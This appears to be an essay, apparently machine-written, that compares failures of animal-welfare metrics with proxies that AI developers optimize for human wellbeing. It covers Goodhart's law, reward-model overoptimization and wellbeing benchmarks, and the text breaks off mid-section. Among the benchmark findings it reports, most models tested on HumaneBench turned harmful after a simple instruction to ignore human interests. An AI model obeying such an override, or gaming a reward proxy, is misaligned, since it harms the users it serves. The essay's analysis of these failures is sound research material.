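# Animal welfare metric failures as analogies for AI systems that optimize human wellbeing

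## Welfare measures, proxies and the four ways they fail

Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal itself, including whether it is in pain, afraid, hungry or at ease. Farmers, inspectors, laboratories and shelters have to judge welfare but cannot observe it directly, so they measure things they can see, such as limps, wounds, deaths or weight gain, and act on the results. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they cannot observe, and the *goal* is what they want to improve. Some of the proxies that farms and regulators relied on stopped tracking the goal once people began to reward them, breed for them or otherwise optimize them.

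Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. A company that wants its chatbot or video feed to benefit people cannot measure that benefit directly from its logs, so it optimizes something the logs do record. The animal cases are instructive only if the proxies fail for the same reasons in both settings, and distinguishing those reasons requires some vocabulary.

### Indicators of an animal's welfare

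Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, equates an animal's welfare with its subjective affective states, present and past: emotions such as fear or nausea, longer moods, and the sum of these over a life. These states are private, so an observer can only infer them from signs such as posture, heart rate, cries or attempts to escape. This is the problem of other minds, and Mason holds that even careful measurement cannot fully solve it.

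Care can still improve an indicator's *construct validity*, meaning how accurately a measure reflects the thing people take it to measure. Mason describes five tests for an indicator of bad feeling:

- Humans who report the feeling show the same sign.
- Animals show it when they face something they would avoid if they could.
- They show it in conditions that would have threatened their ancestors' survival or reproduction in the wild.
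- A drug that alters mood alters the sign.
- The sign rises and falls with other indicators that researchers have already validated.

Each test relies on an assumption, so an indicator deserves more trust the more tests it passes. The drug test, for instance, assumes that the drug affects a mouse's mood the way researchers think it does. No indicator is perfect. Weight loss can be a valid sign that a sick laboratory animal is suffering, but it misses diseases that kill before the animal loses weight, and fluid collecting in the abdomen can hide the loss.

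All five tests examine an indicator before anyone has a reason to optimize it, so passing them is weak evidence that it will remain reliable afterwards.

Welfare indicators are either *resource-based* or *animal-based*. Resource-based indicators record what the animal gets, such as space, bedding or water. Animal-based indicators come from the animal's own body or behaviour, such as its gait or the stress hormones in its blood. A cow can go lame in a well-equipped barn, so resource-based indicators can miss poor welfare. *Optimising the selection of welfare indicators in farm animals* (Day, Ben Haddou et al., 2025) reports that assessors used to rely on resource-based indicators but have moved towards animal-based ones, because welfare is a characteristic of the individual animal and not just of the system that houses it.

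Convenience shapes welfare proxies well before anyone optimizes them. Animal-based indicators, for example, are slow to assess. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol*, a paper on captive chimpanzees, cites a standard protocol for dairy cattle in which 60% of the indicators are animal-based and take up about 90% of the time on the farm. In *Selection of Animal Welfare Indicators for Primates in Rescue Centres*, experts began with 32 animal-based measures and 30 that concerned resources and management. Of the 28 measures they voted to keep, 20 concerned resources and management, perhaps because the experts saw these as more objective and easier to carry out. *A review of existing scientific literature on welfare assessment of farmed species* suggests that health indicators are so numerous for nearly all farmed species partly because injuries and diseases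 are easier to assess than behaviour or mental state.

Assessors can save time by looking for what Day and colleagues, following earlier usage, call *iceberg indicators*, single measures that reflect many others. The usual example is a pig that arrives at slaughter with its tail intact. Nobody docked the tail and no other pig bit it, so an inspector can infer that the farm managed its pigs well enough to prevent biting. The indicator is clever, but it relies on inferring a whole way of keeping pigs from one visible fact, and that inference can go wrong once farmers earn money for intact tails.

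### Three things an AI system might optimize

*Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured by clicks, time spent, messages sent or return visits. A video app that ranks clips by how long people keep watching is optimizing engagement. People may use a product for a long time because they like it or because they have trouble stopping, and engagement measures don't distinguish between the two. Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots over time and found that those who engaged more at the start continued to do so, and that this sustained use was associated with lower well-being later. The indirect associations were tiny (−0.03 for intensity of interaction, −0.02 each for companionship use and self-disclosure), the direct ones were not significant, and such associations do not establish that the chatbots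 lowered well-being.

A *satisfaction report* is a person's own rating of an answer, a product or their life. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is one way to collect it. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimized for well-being, says current practice counts an answer as a success if the user endorses it at the end of the turn. Someone who asks whether to send his sister a furious letter, and gets a warm yes, may well press the button, but that rating doesn't record what he thinks of the advice a month later.

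A *wellbeing score* is a composite number meant to summarize how well someone fares. A developer would be using one if it contacted users after three months, asked about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals (all outcomes that *Position* says developers should measure), averaged the answers and trained the next model to raise the average. Such a score has existed for some time for broilers, chickens raised for meat. The protocol from the European project Welfare Quality has eighteen measures under the four principles of feeding, housing, health and behaviour, and combines them into one result, as *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* explains. A wellbeing score is closer to the goal than minutes watched, but it is still a proxy.

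### Goodhart's law and the parts of a proxy system

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when people start using it for control. The better-known later version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers a scheme that fits most instances. A *regulator* has a goal it cannot reward directly, so it rewards or selects *agents* on a proxy. The paper's opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal) and paid residents (the agents) one cent for each rat's tail (the proxy). Residents handed in large numbers of tails, but people soon saw tailless rats running about the city, perhaps spared so that they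 could breed, and some residents had started farming rats. When the government ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

John and colleagues give three reasons for not rewarding the goal directly. First, many goals are not *legible*, meaning that no one can feasibly observe them. A continuous census of rats was infeasible, and even a perfect census would not have shown whom to pay. Second, no regulator can foresee every consequence of every action. Third, a regulator that has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them, which in practice means reducing everything to one number.

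On this account, a proxy comes under strain only if feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do little or nothing for the goal. Those ways often take less effort than the honest ones, so agents drift towards them. This creates pressure towards failure but doesn't guarantee it. Some proxies hold up because they are so tightly linked to the goal that faking is impossible, and others because somebody higher up punishes the regulator for letting the proxy fail.

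Agents in this scheme do not have to intend anything, or even be alive. In the social media example, the regulator is the company, the proxy is clicks or time on the platform, and the agents are the videos. The ranking promotes whichever videos hold people's attention. Similarly, when a chatbot is trained, the developer is the regulator and the training procedure strengthens whatever kinds of answer score well.

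### The four variants on one dairy farm

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four ways this happens, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In the paper's notation, each possible world state *s* has a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s). A regulator sees only M, picks a threshold *c*, and accepts the states where M(s) ≥ c. Raising *c* means optimizing harder.

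One invented example can illustrate all four failures. A dairy company buys milk from several hundred farms and wants the cows to live well. Once a year, an inspector watches each herd walk and records the percentage of cows that walk without a limp. This percentage is the farm's lameness score, M, and 100 is the best score. G is how well the cows live, and this example assumes the same scale for G to keep the arithmetic simple.

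**Regressional.** At first the company only chooses: it renews contracts with farms above a cut-off. The simple model is M = G + noise, where the noise might be a wet floor on inspection day or an inspector in a generous mood. Farms with very high scores tend to have good herds *and* good luck, so selecting for the score also selects for the luck. Say that G averages 60 across farms with a standard deviation of 10, and that the noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 as well, both following bell curves. The expected welfare of a herd that scores 90 is then

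60 + [10² / (10² + 10²)] × (90 − 60) = 75.

Half of the apparent excellence was luck. The company should still prefer farms that score 90 to farms that score 80, because their expected true scores are 75 and 70, but it shouldn't take the 90 at face value. Garrabrant's post describes this variant as the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy differs from the goal. The post recommends correcting the overestimate with a second proxy whose error is independent, which here would mean sending a different inspector on a different day.

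**Extremal.** Now set the noise aside and suppose that the inspections are perfectly accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant's model has a relation that changes past a threshold *a*:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Suppose *a* is 90, *x* is 0 and *y* is −30. Among ordinary farms, sound feet come from good floors, regular hoof trimming and time at pasture, so herds with higher scores also have better lives. The few herds above 90 come from a different sort of farm, where cows spend the whole year in small, softly bedded pens and rarely hurt their feet because they hardly walk. When the company raises its cut-off from 85 to 92, it replaces herds whose lives rate 85 or better with herds whose lives rate in the sixties. This happens without anyone cheating or changing a barn, and a second inspector would not help because the score is correct.

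That is the *change in regime* version. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe *model insufficiency*, in which the relation is the same everywhere but the regulator learned too simple a form of it. If the company had studied only herds that scored between 50 and 80, a straight line would have fitted well, and the company would not have predicted the bend at higher scores.

**Causal.** So far the company has chosen among farms without changing them. Causal Goodhart begins when the regulator intervenes in the system and alters the links that made the proxy informative. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish these failures by where the regulator intervenes.

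The company may intervene on a *shared cause* of the score and welfare. Hard concrete floors make cows lame and also make their lives worse in other ways, so the company lays rubber mats in every barn. The cows benefit, but differences in flooring were a large part of why a low score indicated a badly kept herd, and those differences are now gone. The remaining relation between score and welfare depends on the other influences on each, so if the company keeps relying on the score as before, it will improve welfare less than it expects.

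The company may also intervene on an *intermediary*, a link in the chain from goal to proxy. Pain is one such link, because diseased feet hurt and cows in pain limp. If the company's vet gives every herd a painkiller the night before inspection, scores go up, but the feet are as diseased as before and the cows gain only one comfortable day.

The bluntest case is *metric manipulation*, where the regulator sets the proxy itself. The company tells its inspectors to record slight limps as sound.

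Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator can fully understand the relationships it relies on and still break them by acting. Their example is a builder who has a good model of wind speed but puts up so many windmills that the wind changes. Garrabrant's post gives a way to recognise this variant: the failure occurs when the regulator makes the proxy high, but not when the regulator only looks for cases where it is already high.

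In **adversarial** failure, the last of the four, the farmers act too. The company announces a bonus for high scores. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the goal of the agent, here the farmer, changes from G_A to G_A + M, which is whatever the farmer wanted before plus the score. The farmer then looks for another cause of the score, Y, that was constant or invisible when the company chose its measure. One such cause is which cows are in the barn on inspection day. Farmers used to show the whole herd because they had no reason not to. Now they move the lame cows to a shed behind the hill for the day so that the inspector won't see them.

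Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. They call the story "supposed"; the rats of Hanoi are a better-documented example. They also describe a *non-causal* cobra effect, in which the farmer doesn't break any causal link but pushes so hard on the score that the regressional or extremal failure gets worse. Moving the herd into those small soft pens to earn the bonus would be an example.

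The subtlest case is adversarial but involves no bonus. In it, a broker proposes farms to the company and earns a different commission on each. The company's score is M = G + X, where X is the inspector's error, and the broker has worked out which herds the inspector overrates. The broker ranks farms by commission *times* X. If X averages zero and has nothing to do with commissions, this ranking is unrelated to commission across all farms. But the farms that clear the company's cut-off mostly have a positive X, and among those a larger commission means a higher rank. The company's own selection therefore serves the broker, even though the broker hasn't tampered with the herds or the records.

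### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse, and none collapses in the simple noise model. The score is as imperfect a guide after the company uses it as it was before, and a higher score is still better. It is true but already well known that imperfect measurement leads to imperfect choices. The paper would either drop the category or reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

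This seems right about the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed. But whether higher is still better depends on how the noise is distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) both treat the tails of the error, meaning how often it is very large, as decisive. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimizing the proxy stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, hard optimization becomes useless and can lower the goal.

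The dairy farm example shows a crude version of this if we keep the earlier bell curves, let them run past 100 for simplicity, and add a clerk who mistypes one record in a hundred as 100, regardless of the herd. With a cut-off of 90, the accepted herds have an average welfare of about 71. With a cut-off of 99, the average falls to about 65, because most of the farms that pass now do so through typing errors, and their herds have ordinary welfare. This happens without a change of regime, an intervention or cheating, so the regressional variant belongs among the four, though the mild form people usually encounter probably doesn't deserve to be called a law.

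The other main complaint in *Some Comments* is that "adversarial" is too broad. The label covers hiding lame cows, falsifying the record and exploiting a badly drawn bonus threshold, which are different things to guard against. Manheim largely grants this. He says the 2018 paper itself called the adversarial case less clear than the others, and that his later work treats every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. John and colleagues reach a similar view. They class the regressional and extremal variants as problems of *inference*, where the regulator draws a wrong conclusion from the proxy, and the causal and adversarial ones as problems of *control*, where somebody's action changes the world. On their account, causal and adversarial failures are functionally equivalent and differ only in the mechanism that drives up the proxy.

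The categories are also hard to tell apart in practice. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies them to the effects of having power without settling on one. Deliberately deceiving the powerful seems to be adversarial Goodhart, but merely agreeing more often with people of higher status seems to be regressional.

The taxonomy can help compare animals with AI systems without putting every failure under exactly one heading, because each label names something whose removal would stop the failure, and so suggests a different repair. If the problem is noise, the regulator needs more or better measurement. If the link between measure and goal changes at extreme values, the regulator should stop short of maximizing the measure. If the regulator's own intervention broke the link, someone has to find out what actually causes the goal and work on that. If agents game the score, the regulator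 can hide the measure, weaken the reward or have someone else keep the records. A case with two labels, like the farmer with the soft pens, probably needs two repairs. The breadth of "adversarial" is manageable if the report states who did what to the measure in each case.

### What a sound analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that a further similarity exists. A later edition of the entry distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, which is to suggest ideas, from their justificatory role, which is to give reasons for believing something. The heuristic role requires very little resemblance. If thinking about the cows in the back shed leads an auditor to ask who is missing from a chatbot's user survey, the comparison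 has been useful, whatever the audit finds.

The philosopher Mary Hesse, whose account the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes, held that in a fruitful scientific analogy the corresponding parts are similar and causal relations connect the parts within each domain. By this standard, an analogy between proxies justifies a conclusion only if the same mechanism operates in both domains and no difference between them disables it. Showing that a metric rose with bad results both on a farm and in an app is not enough.

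A farm's welfare score rises when lame cows drop out of the count. A chatbot company's average satisfaction score rises for the same reason, whether or not anybody planned it, if the company surveys only current users and those who felt worse have left. Unlike cows, users can leave of their own accord and say why. If the company contacts former users and enough of them answer, dropout no longer inflates the average, and the analogy stops applying to that survey. If it doesn't contact them, the average stays inflated. The harm may also differ, because a person who has quit an unhelpful chatbot may be better off for it, while the uncounted cow is still lame. The analogy therefore supports the conclusion that the average is too high, but not that the missing users are suffering.

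*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticises Paul Bartha's leading account of analogy for relying on words such as "essential", "causal" and "relevant" that remain ambiguous, and this test's use of "disables" is open to the same criticism. The best available protection is to describe the mechanism concretely enough that a fact could contradict it. "Lame cows leave the count before the inspector arrives" meets that standard because someone can check the shed.

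## Regressional failure: stress hormones, composite scores and wellbeing benchmarks

A buyer who chooses farms on a noisy score gets lower welfare, on average, than one who can choose on welfare itself. Suppose that true welfare across farms follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and that measurement error independently follows the same distribution. The score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The top 1% of a standard normal distribution average 2.67, so the top 1% of farms by score average 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. Welfare and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each supplies half of that average, and the chosen farms average only 1.88 in true welfare. Choosing the top 1% on true welfare would give an average of 2.67.

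This is a disappointing result, but 1.88 is still better than about 97% of all farms, and fewer than one in a hundred of the chosen farms is worse than average. Selecting harder also continues to help: the top 0.1% by score average 2.38 in true welfare. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper about training language models, prove the rule behind the earlier dairy calculation. If goal and error are independent and normal, the expected goal rises with the score in a straight line whose slope is

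Var(goal) / [Var(goal) + Var(error)],

which is one half here. The slope cannot be negative, so error of this kind cannot by itself make the selected farms worse than farms picked at random.

Believing the score can still do damage. If the buyer cancels vet visits to every farm that scores above 3, the herds that lose visits average about 1.75 in true welfare. The rule also assumes that the error is independent of welfare and has thin tails, and real measures can violate both assumptions.

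### Stress hormones as a measure of welfare

Animal welfare science began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists still regarded talk of animals' mental states as unscientific. Browning and Veit (2023) argue in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* that researchers in the field wanted to be taken seriously, so they allied themselves with veterinary science and physiology. They chose indicators that looked objective, such as heart rate and the level of glucocorticoids in blood, faeces or other tissue, which let them measure stress without mentioning feelings. These indicators also suited the dominant definition of welfare at the time, how well an animal copes with its situation.

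Glucocorticoids, such as cortisol, are hormones that help the body release energy when it needs to act. Fear and pain raise their levels, but so do exercise, mating and waking up. Catching an animal to take its blood can also raise them, but long-lasting stress sometimes leaves them normal or even low. A high reading therefore shows that the body is mobilizing energy, which can happen whether or not the animal is having a bad time.

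A low blood cortisol reading may not distinguish an animal that is bored but undisturbed from one that is contentedly asleep in the sun. Browning and Veit say that the excessive focus on stress is part of why researchers overlooked *positive welfare*, an animal's capacity for good experiences, for so long. They point to the many studies that measure how a change in housing affects glucocorticoids and then make recommendations without much discussion of what the levels represent.

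Browning and Veit describe this as a proxy failure in the sense of John and colleagues, whose paper their commentary answers. The goal is better lives for animals, and the proxies are stress markers. The agents are scientists, industry professionals and policy makers, and the regulator is the whole system of consumers, institutions and public opinion that rewards them. This arrangement is much looser than a company paying farmers for a score. Browning and Veit say that incentives to reduce stress made the markers worse proxies over time, but they could equally be describing a measure that left out half of welfare from the start and was then overused. Both are bad for animals, but only the first is a Goodhart effect.

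The omission matters for the arithmetic because it makes the error depend on welfare. Say that a farm's score is its herd's *lack* of stress hormones. Where cows get to run about and explore, their hormones go up and their score goes down, although their lives may be better for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the usual assumption that goal and error are independent. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, and both are normal, then the goal rises with the score at a rate that approaches

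(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The paper proves this for cases where the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the rate positive. Otherwise, the rate can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, it is −0.25, so a buyer who selects for hormone readings that suggest calm would tend to get worse lives. The score here is negatively correlated with welfare even before anyone optimizes for it. Browning and Veit do not suggest that stress markers are generally this bad, but the possibility is a reason to check what else affects a marker before treating the rest of its variation as harmless noise.

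### How one measure can take over a composite

The obvious response to a narrow marker is to combine several measures, as the Welfare Quality protocols do for farm animals. A composite score can still depend mostly on one measure, because a measure's influence depends on both its official weight and how much it varies from farm to farm.

A hypothetical dairy scheme, for example, scores each farm out of 100 on feeding, housing, health and behaviour, and averages the four scores. Every farm gets between 55 and 65 on each of housing, health and behaviour. The feeding score is 100 if the barn has enough drinkers for the herd and 20 if it doesn't. Farms with enough drinkers therefore get an overall score between 66 and 74, and farms without them get between 46 and 54. Although water officially has only a quarter of the weight, it determines which farms are in the top class, and a farmer can get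 there just by adding drinkers.

This isn't cheating, because the cows do need the water. But a shopper who reads "top class" on the carton will probably think of cows with sound feet and space to lie down, and the label carries almost no information about either.

### Benchmarks that rate AI for human wellbeing

Several groups now publish composite scores for how well AI models serve people's wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the first, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the team built under the direction of the technology company Gloo. It covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of its 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy.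 The rest ask for advice in realistic situations.

AI models grade the advice. Each judge model plays an expert in one dimension, such as a financial professional, and answers yes-or-no questions about the advice ("Is the response actionable?"). Judges from other dimensions also grade the advice if they rate it as relevant to their own, so advice about retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family also gets a relationships score. Each dimension has three components: the exam score, the score for advice on its own questions, and the score for advice on other dimensions' questions. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100.

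Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that high scores could not hide a low one. It also gives great influence to whichever component varies most in proportional terms. For character, all the models scored between 81 and 91 on graded advice, but between 6 and 80 on an exam drawn from a standard set of questions about moral scenarios. A model's character score therefore depends mainly on the exam. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11 on the exam and 61 overall. If it had scored 80, as o3 did, with its other results unchanged, its overall score would have risen by about six points, level with o1 and o4-mini. Skill at such questions may go with giving people good moral advice, but the advice scores hardly reflect such a link.

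The choice of dimensions also affects the score. Six of the seven come from a framework by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. The benchmark adds faith as the seventh, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Faith was o3's weakest dimension, at 43, and without it o3's overall score would have been 78.

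The grading rubric subtracts 100 points for a reply that promotes harmful behaviour but then raises every negative total to zero, so a dangerous reply scores the same as a useless one. Averaging further reduces the effect of a harmful reply. The benchmark has about 57 advice questions on health, so one disastrous reply among them lowers o3's overall score by roughly 0.06 points through that component. The geometric mean lowers the score of a model that is bad throughout a dimension, but it barely changes the score of one that is usually excellent and very occasionally terrible.

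*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) revised the benchmark and tested how much the scores depend on the judges' values. It cut the questions to 807, raised the share that call for open-ended advice to about 57%, and scored 20 models twice on the same questions, first with a pluralistic rubric and then with a Christian rubric and Christian expert judges. The average fell from 78 to 61, and every model lost between 10 and 22 points. Two versions of Grok led under the pluralistic rubric with 85 but got 63 under the Christian one, where the Chinese model Qwen3 led with 70.

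In one of the paper's examples, a person is struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical reply recommends a journal, a therapist and time, and says that forgiveness can help the person who forgives. This reply scores low under the Christian rubric because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping. A reply that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer scores high. The two panels are aiming at different goals, so adding more judges would not average out their disagreement.

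The revision also shows how little the absolute scores mean. Under the pluralistic rubric, the five models tested in both rounds each scored 12 to 15 points higher on the revised test. The original paper set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment with flourishing, though it described this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. o3 moved closer to it, rising from 72 to 84, but much of that gain seems to have come from the change of test.

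HumaneBench, a benchmark by the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, measures how far models protect people's wellbeing even when a prompt tells them to disregard humane principles, according to Built In. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% began to act harmfully after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. Only four stayed prosocial under pressure: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A score taken only under normal conditions would have missed nearly all of this difference.

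None of these tests follows a user over time. Skytland and colleagues say theirs does not measure what later happens to people's behaviour or spiritual lives. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an essay by someone then working on HumaneBench, says the benchmark looks at single replies and that studying dependence requires methods that track patterns over time. *Position* explains that many small nudges can add up to harm, such as a growing reliance on the chatbot or a belief that hardens over weeks, and that a model can cause such harm while passing every single-session test.

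A newer benchmark solves part of the problem. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a system in which outside experts propose the metrics and check the scenarios, the conversations and the AI judges' verdicts. The team repeats the judging and varies the weights to see how much the results change, which is the right way to look for a hidden drinker problem. MIT Media Lab and its partners ran ten models through 48,540 multi-turn conversations, but the users were simulated. The results can therefore show what a chatbot tends to do over a long exchange, but not whether it improves or harms people's lives.

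*Position* notes that real outcomes are delayed and hard to observe at scale, and that feedback becomes sparse and noisy over long horizons. A developer who replaced its benchmark with a three-month follow-up might therefore get a measure that is closer to the goal but much less precise. By the arithmetic above, that can still be an improvement, because independent noise reduces the benefit of selection, while an omission can push selection in the wrong direction.

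### When the shortfall becomes a loss

Choosing the best of ten finished models is fairly weak selection. Training selects much more strongly, and there the straight-line rule has failed in experiments. Developers commonly train chatbots against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized answers against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

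The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. One of their two methods was *best-of-n*, in which the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, and beyond it the optimized answers are worse than the ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

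Independent normal error cannot produce this fall. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional error, but think the fall itself is mainly extremal, meaning that the answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward answers of absurd length. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh ratings and retraining the proxy along the way reduces the fall but not the regressional part of the gap. They also warn that their gold model leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they really want, the difference that matters most for wellbeing.

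Heavy-tailed error can cause a loss without such a change of range, as the mistyped records in the dairy example did. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works this out for several distributions. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. If the goal is bounded and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises and then falls.

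The fall occurs because, under a power law, the higher the threshold an error exceeds, the further it tends to exceed it. On a welfare score with such errors and a very high cut-off, a bad farm needs a larger error than a good one to pass. The few bad farms that pass therefore tend to land further above the cut-off, so the highest scores among accepted farms tend to belong to the worst ones. Raising the cut-off further removes good farms first. In this model, the average welfare of accepted farms eventually falls back to, but not below, that of farms chosen at random.

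El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be even worse if the error depends on the goal. If the error's tail is heaviest for the worst cases, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit. The zero floor in the Flourishing AI Benchmark is a small example of how such a tail could arise. The score cannot go below zero, but a reply can do very large harm, so the benchmark overrates the most harmful replies the most.

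For heavy-tailed errors, they offer a rough limit on selectivity. If proxy and goal correlate at ρ, it can be counterproductive to accept a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, however, a correlation of 0.9 supports very strict selection. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore differ greatly in how safe they are to optimize, and a validation study that reports only the correlation would not reveal this difference.

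El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user has a fixed underlying taste but a momentary preference that drifts towards whatever they have already consumed. The developer's measure captures the taste exactly but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure got 61,099 on it but 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation should not count as compelling evidence about real systems, and the drift makes the failure partly causal. The result does show that a strong correlation across all candidates is little guide to how well the top-scoring one meets the goal.

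Developers would like to stop optimizing at the peak, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate it in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what people really want. Gao and colleagues did predict their curve, but they had a gold model to check against, and no such model exists for a chatbot's effect on someone's life.

### Whether a few good measures are enough

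Browning and Veit propose reducing proxy failure in animal welfare science by adding measures that capture what stress markers miss, and choosing a few that represent different aspects of welfare. John and colleagues are less hopeful. They describe a *proxy treadmill*, in which the regulator adds or repairs a measure, the agents adapt, the measure drifts from the goal, and the regulator has to start again. Browning and Veit reply that the cycle need not continue forever, because a few well-chosen proxies could stabilize through their combined causal link to welfare.

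Combining measures does help against plain noise. If each of four measures has as much error as the single score at the start of this section, and the errors are independent, the top 1% of farms by average score have a mean true welfare of 2.38 instead of 1.88. With nine measures the figure is 2.53, close to the 2.67 of a perfect measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also calls combining several proxies a promising direction, but leaves the method to future work.

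The gain shrinks quickly when measures share their errors. If half of each measure's error variance is shared by all of them, four measures give 2.09, and adding more cannot raise the figure above 2.18. Heart rate and glucocorticoids both rise when an animal runs, so combining them corrects little. Two AI benchmarks that both use AI judges and single replies may have the same problem. This supports Browning and Veit's proposal that the measures should represent *different aspects* of welfare, so a long list of stress markers would not be enough.

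When errors are heavy-tailed, it is better to require a farm to pass each measure separately than to average the measures, because one absurdly high reading can raise the average enough to hide poor results elsewhere. If the clerk from the dairy example makes those typing errors independently on three measures, only one farm in a million passes all three by typing error alone.

This arithmetic doesn't address the treadmill, which starts when agents respond to the measures. Averaging removes errors unrelated to anyone's behaviour, but an agent who gains from a high score will look for whichever measure is easiest to change. Browning and Veit's answer has to rest on the causal link between the measures and welfare. If the measures are close enough to welfare, the easiest way to improve them all is to treat the animals better. That is plausible for some sets of measures and false for others,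 and their short commentary gives no example of a set that stabilised after people began to earn money from it. The move from stress markers to positive welfare is consistent with both views, since it could be the last change of measures or the first of many. The revisions to the Flourishing AI Benchmark don't settle the matter either, because its makers replaced questions that reviewers found unbalanced or hard to grade, not questions that developers had learned to exploit. A better test would be a welfare scheme that has paid farmers on the same few measures for ten years, with an outside assessor checking whether high-scoring herds still live better.

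## Extremal failure: growth, milk yield and heavy use of chatbots

Farmers judged animals' welfare by their production long before anyone could measure stress hormones. The reasoning is that a cow that gives plenty of milk or a chick that gains weight quickly must be faring well, because an animal faring badly couldn't do so. Using production as a welfare indicator also takes very little extra work, since farmers already weigh the milk and the birds to sell them.

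The reasoning has some force, because sick, starved and frightened animals grow more slowly and produce less. *Human Relationships with Domestic and Other Animals* explains that animals spend energy on coping with stress and pain, which makes them less efficient producers. Temperament seems to matter too, since calm livestock gain weight faster than excitable ones, according to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*. If a farmer keeps the same breed in two barns and one group grows a fifth more slowly, the farmer has good reason to look for disease, bad air or a broken feeder.

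But the same review reports that selecting pigs for fast lean growth favoured lines that were more fearful and excitable. These lines also had more porcine stress syndrome, an inherited disorder in which stress can kill the pig. Breeding for growth therefore won't necessarily produce calm animals, even though calm animals may well grow faster than nervous ones in an ordinary herd.

### Why the relation can reverse

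*Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* suggests an explanation. An animal has limited resources, and selection for one trait may direct more of them to that trait, leaving less for everything else.

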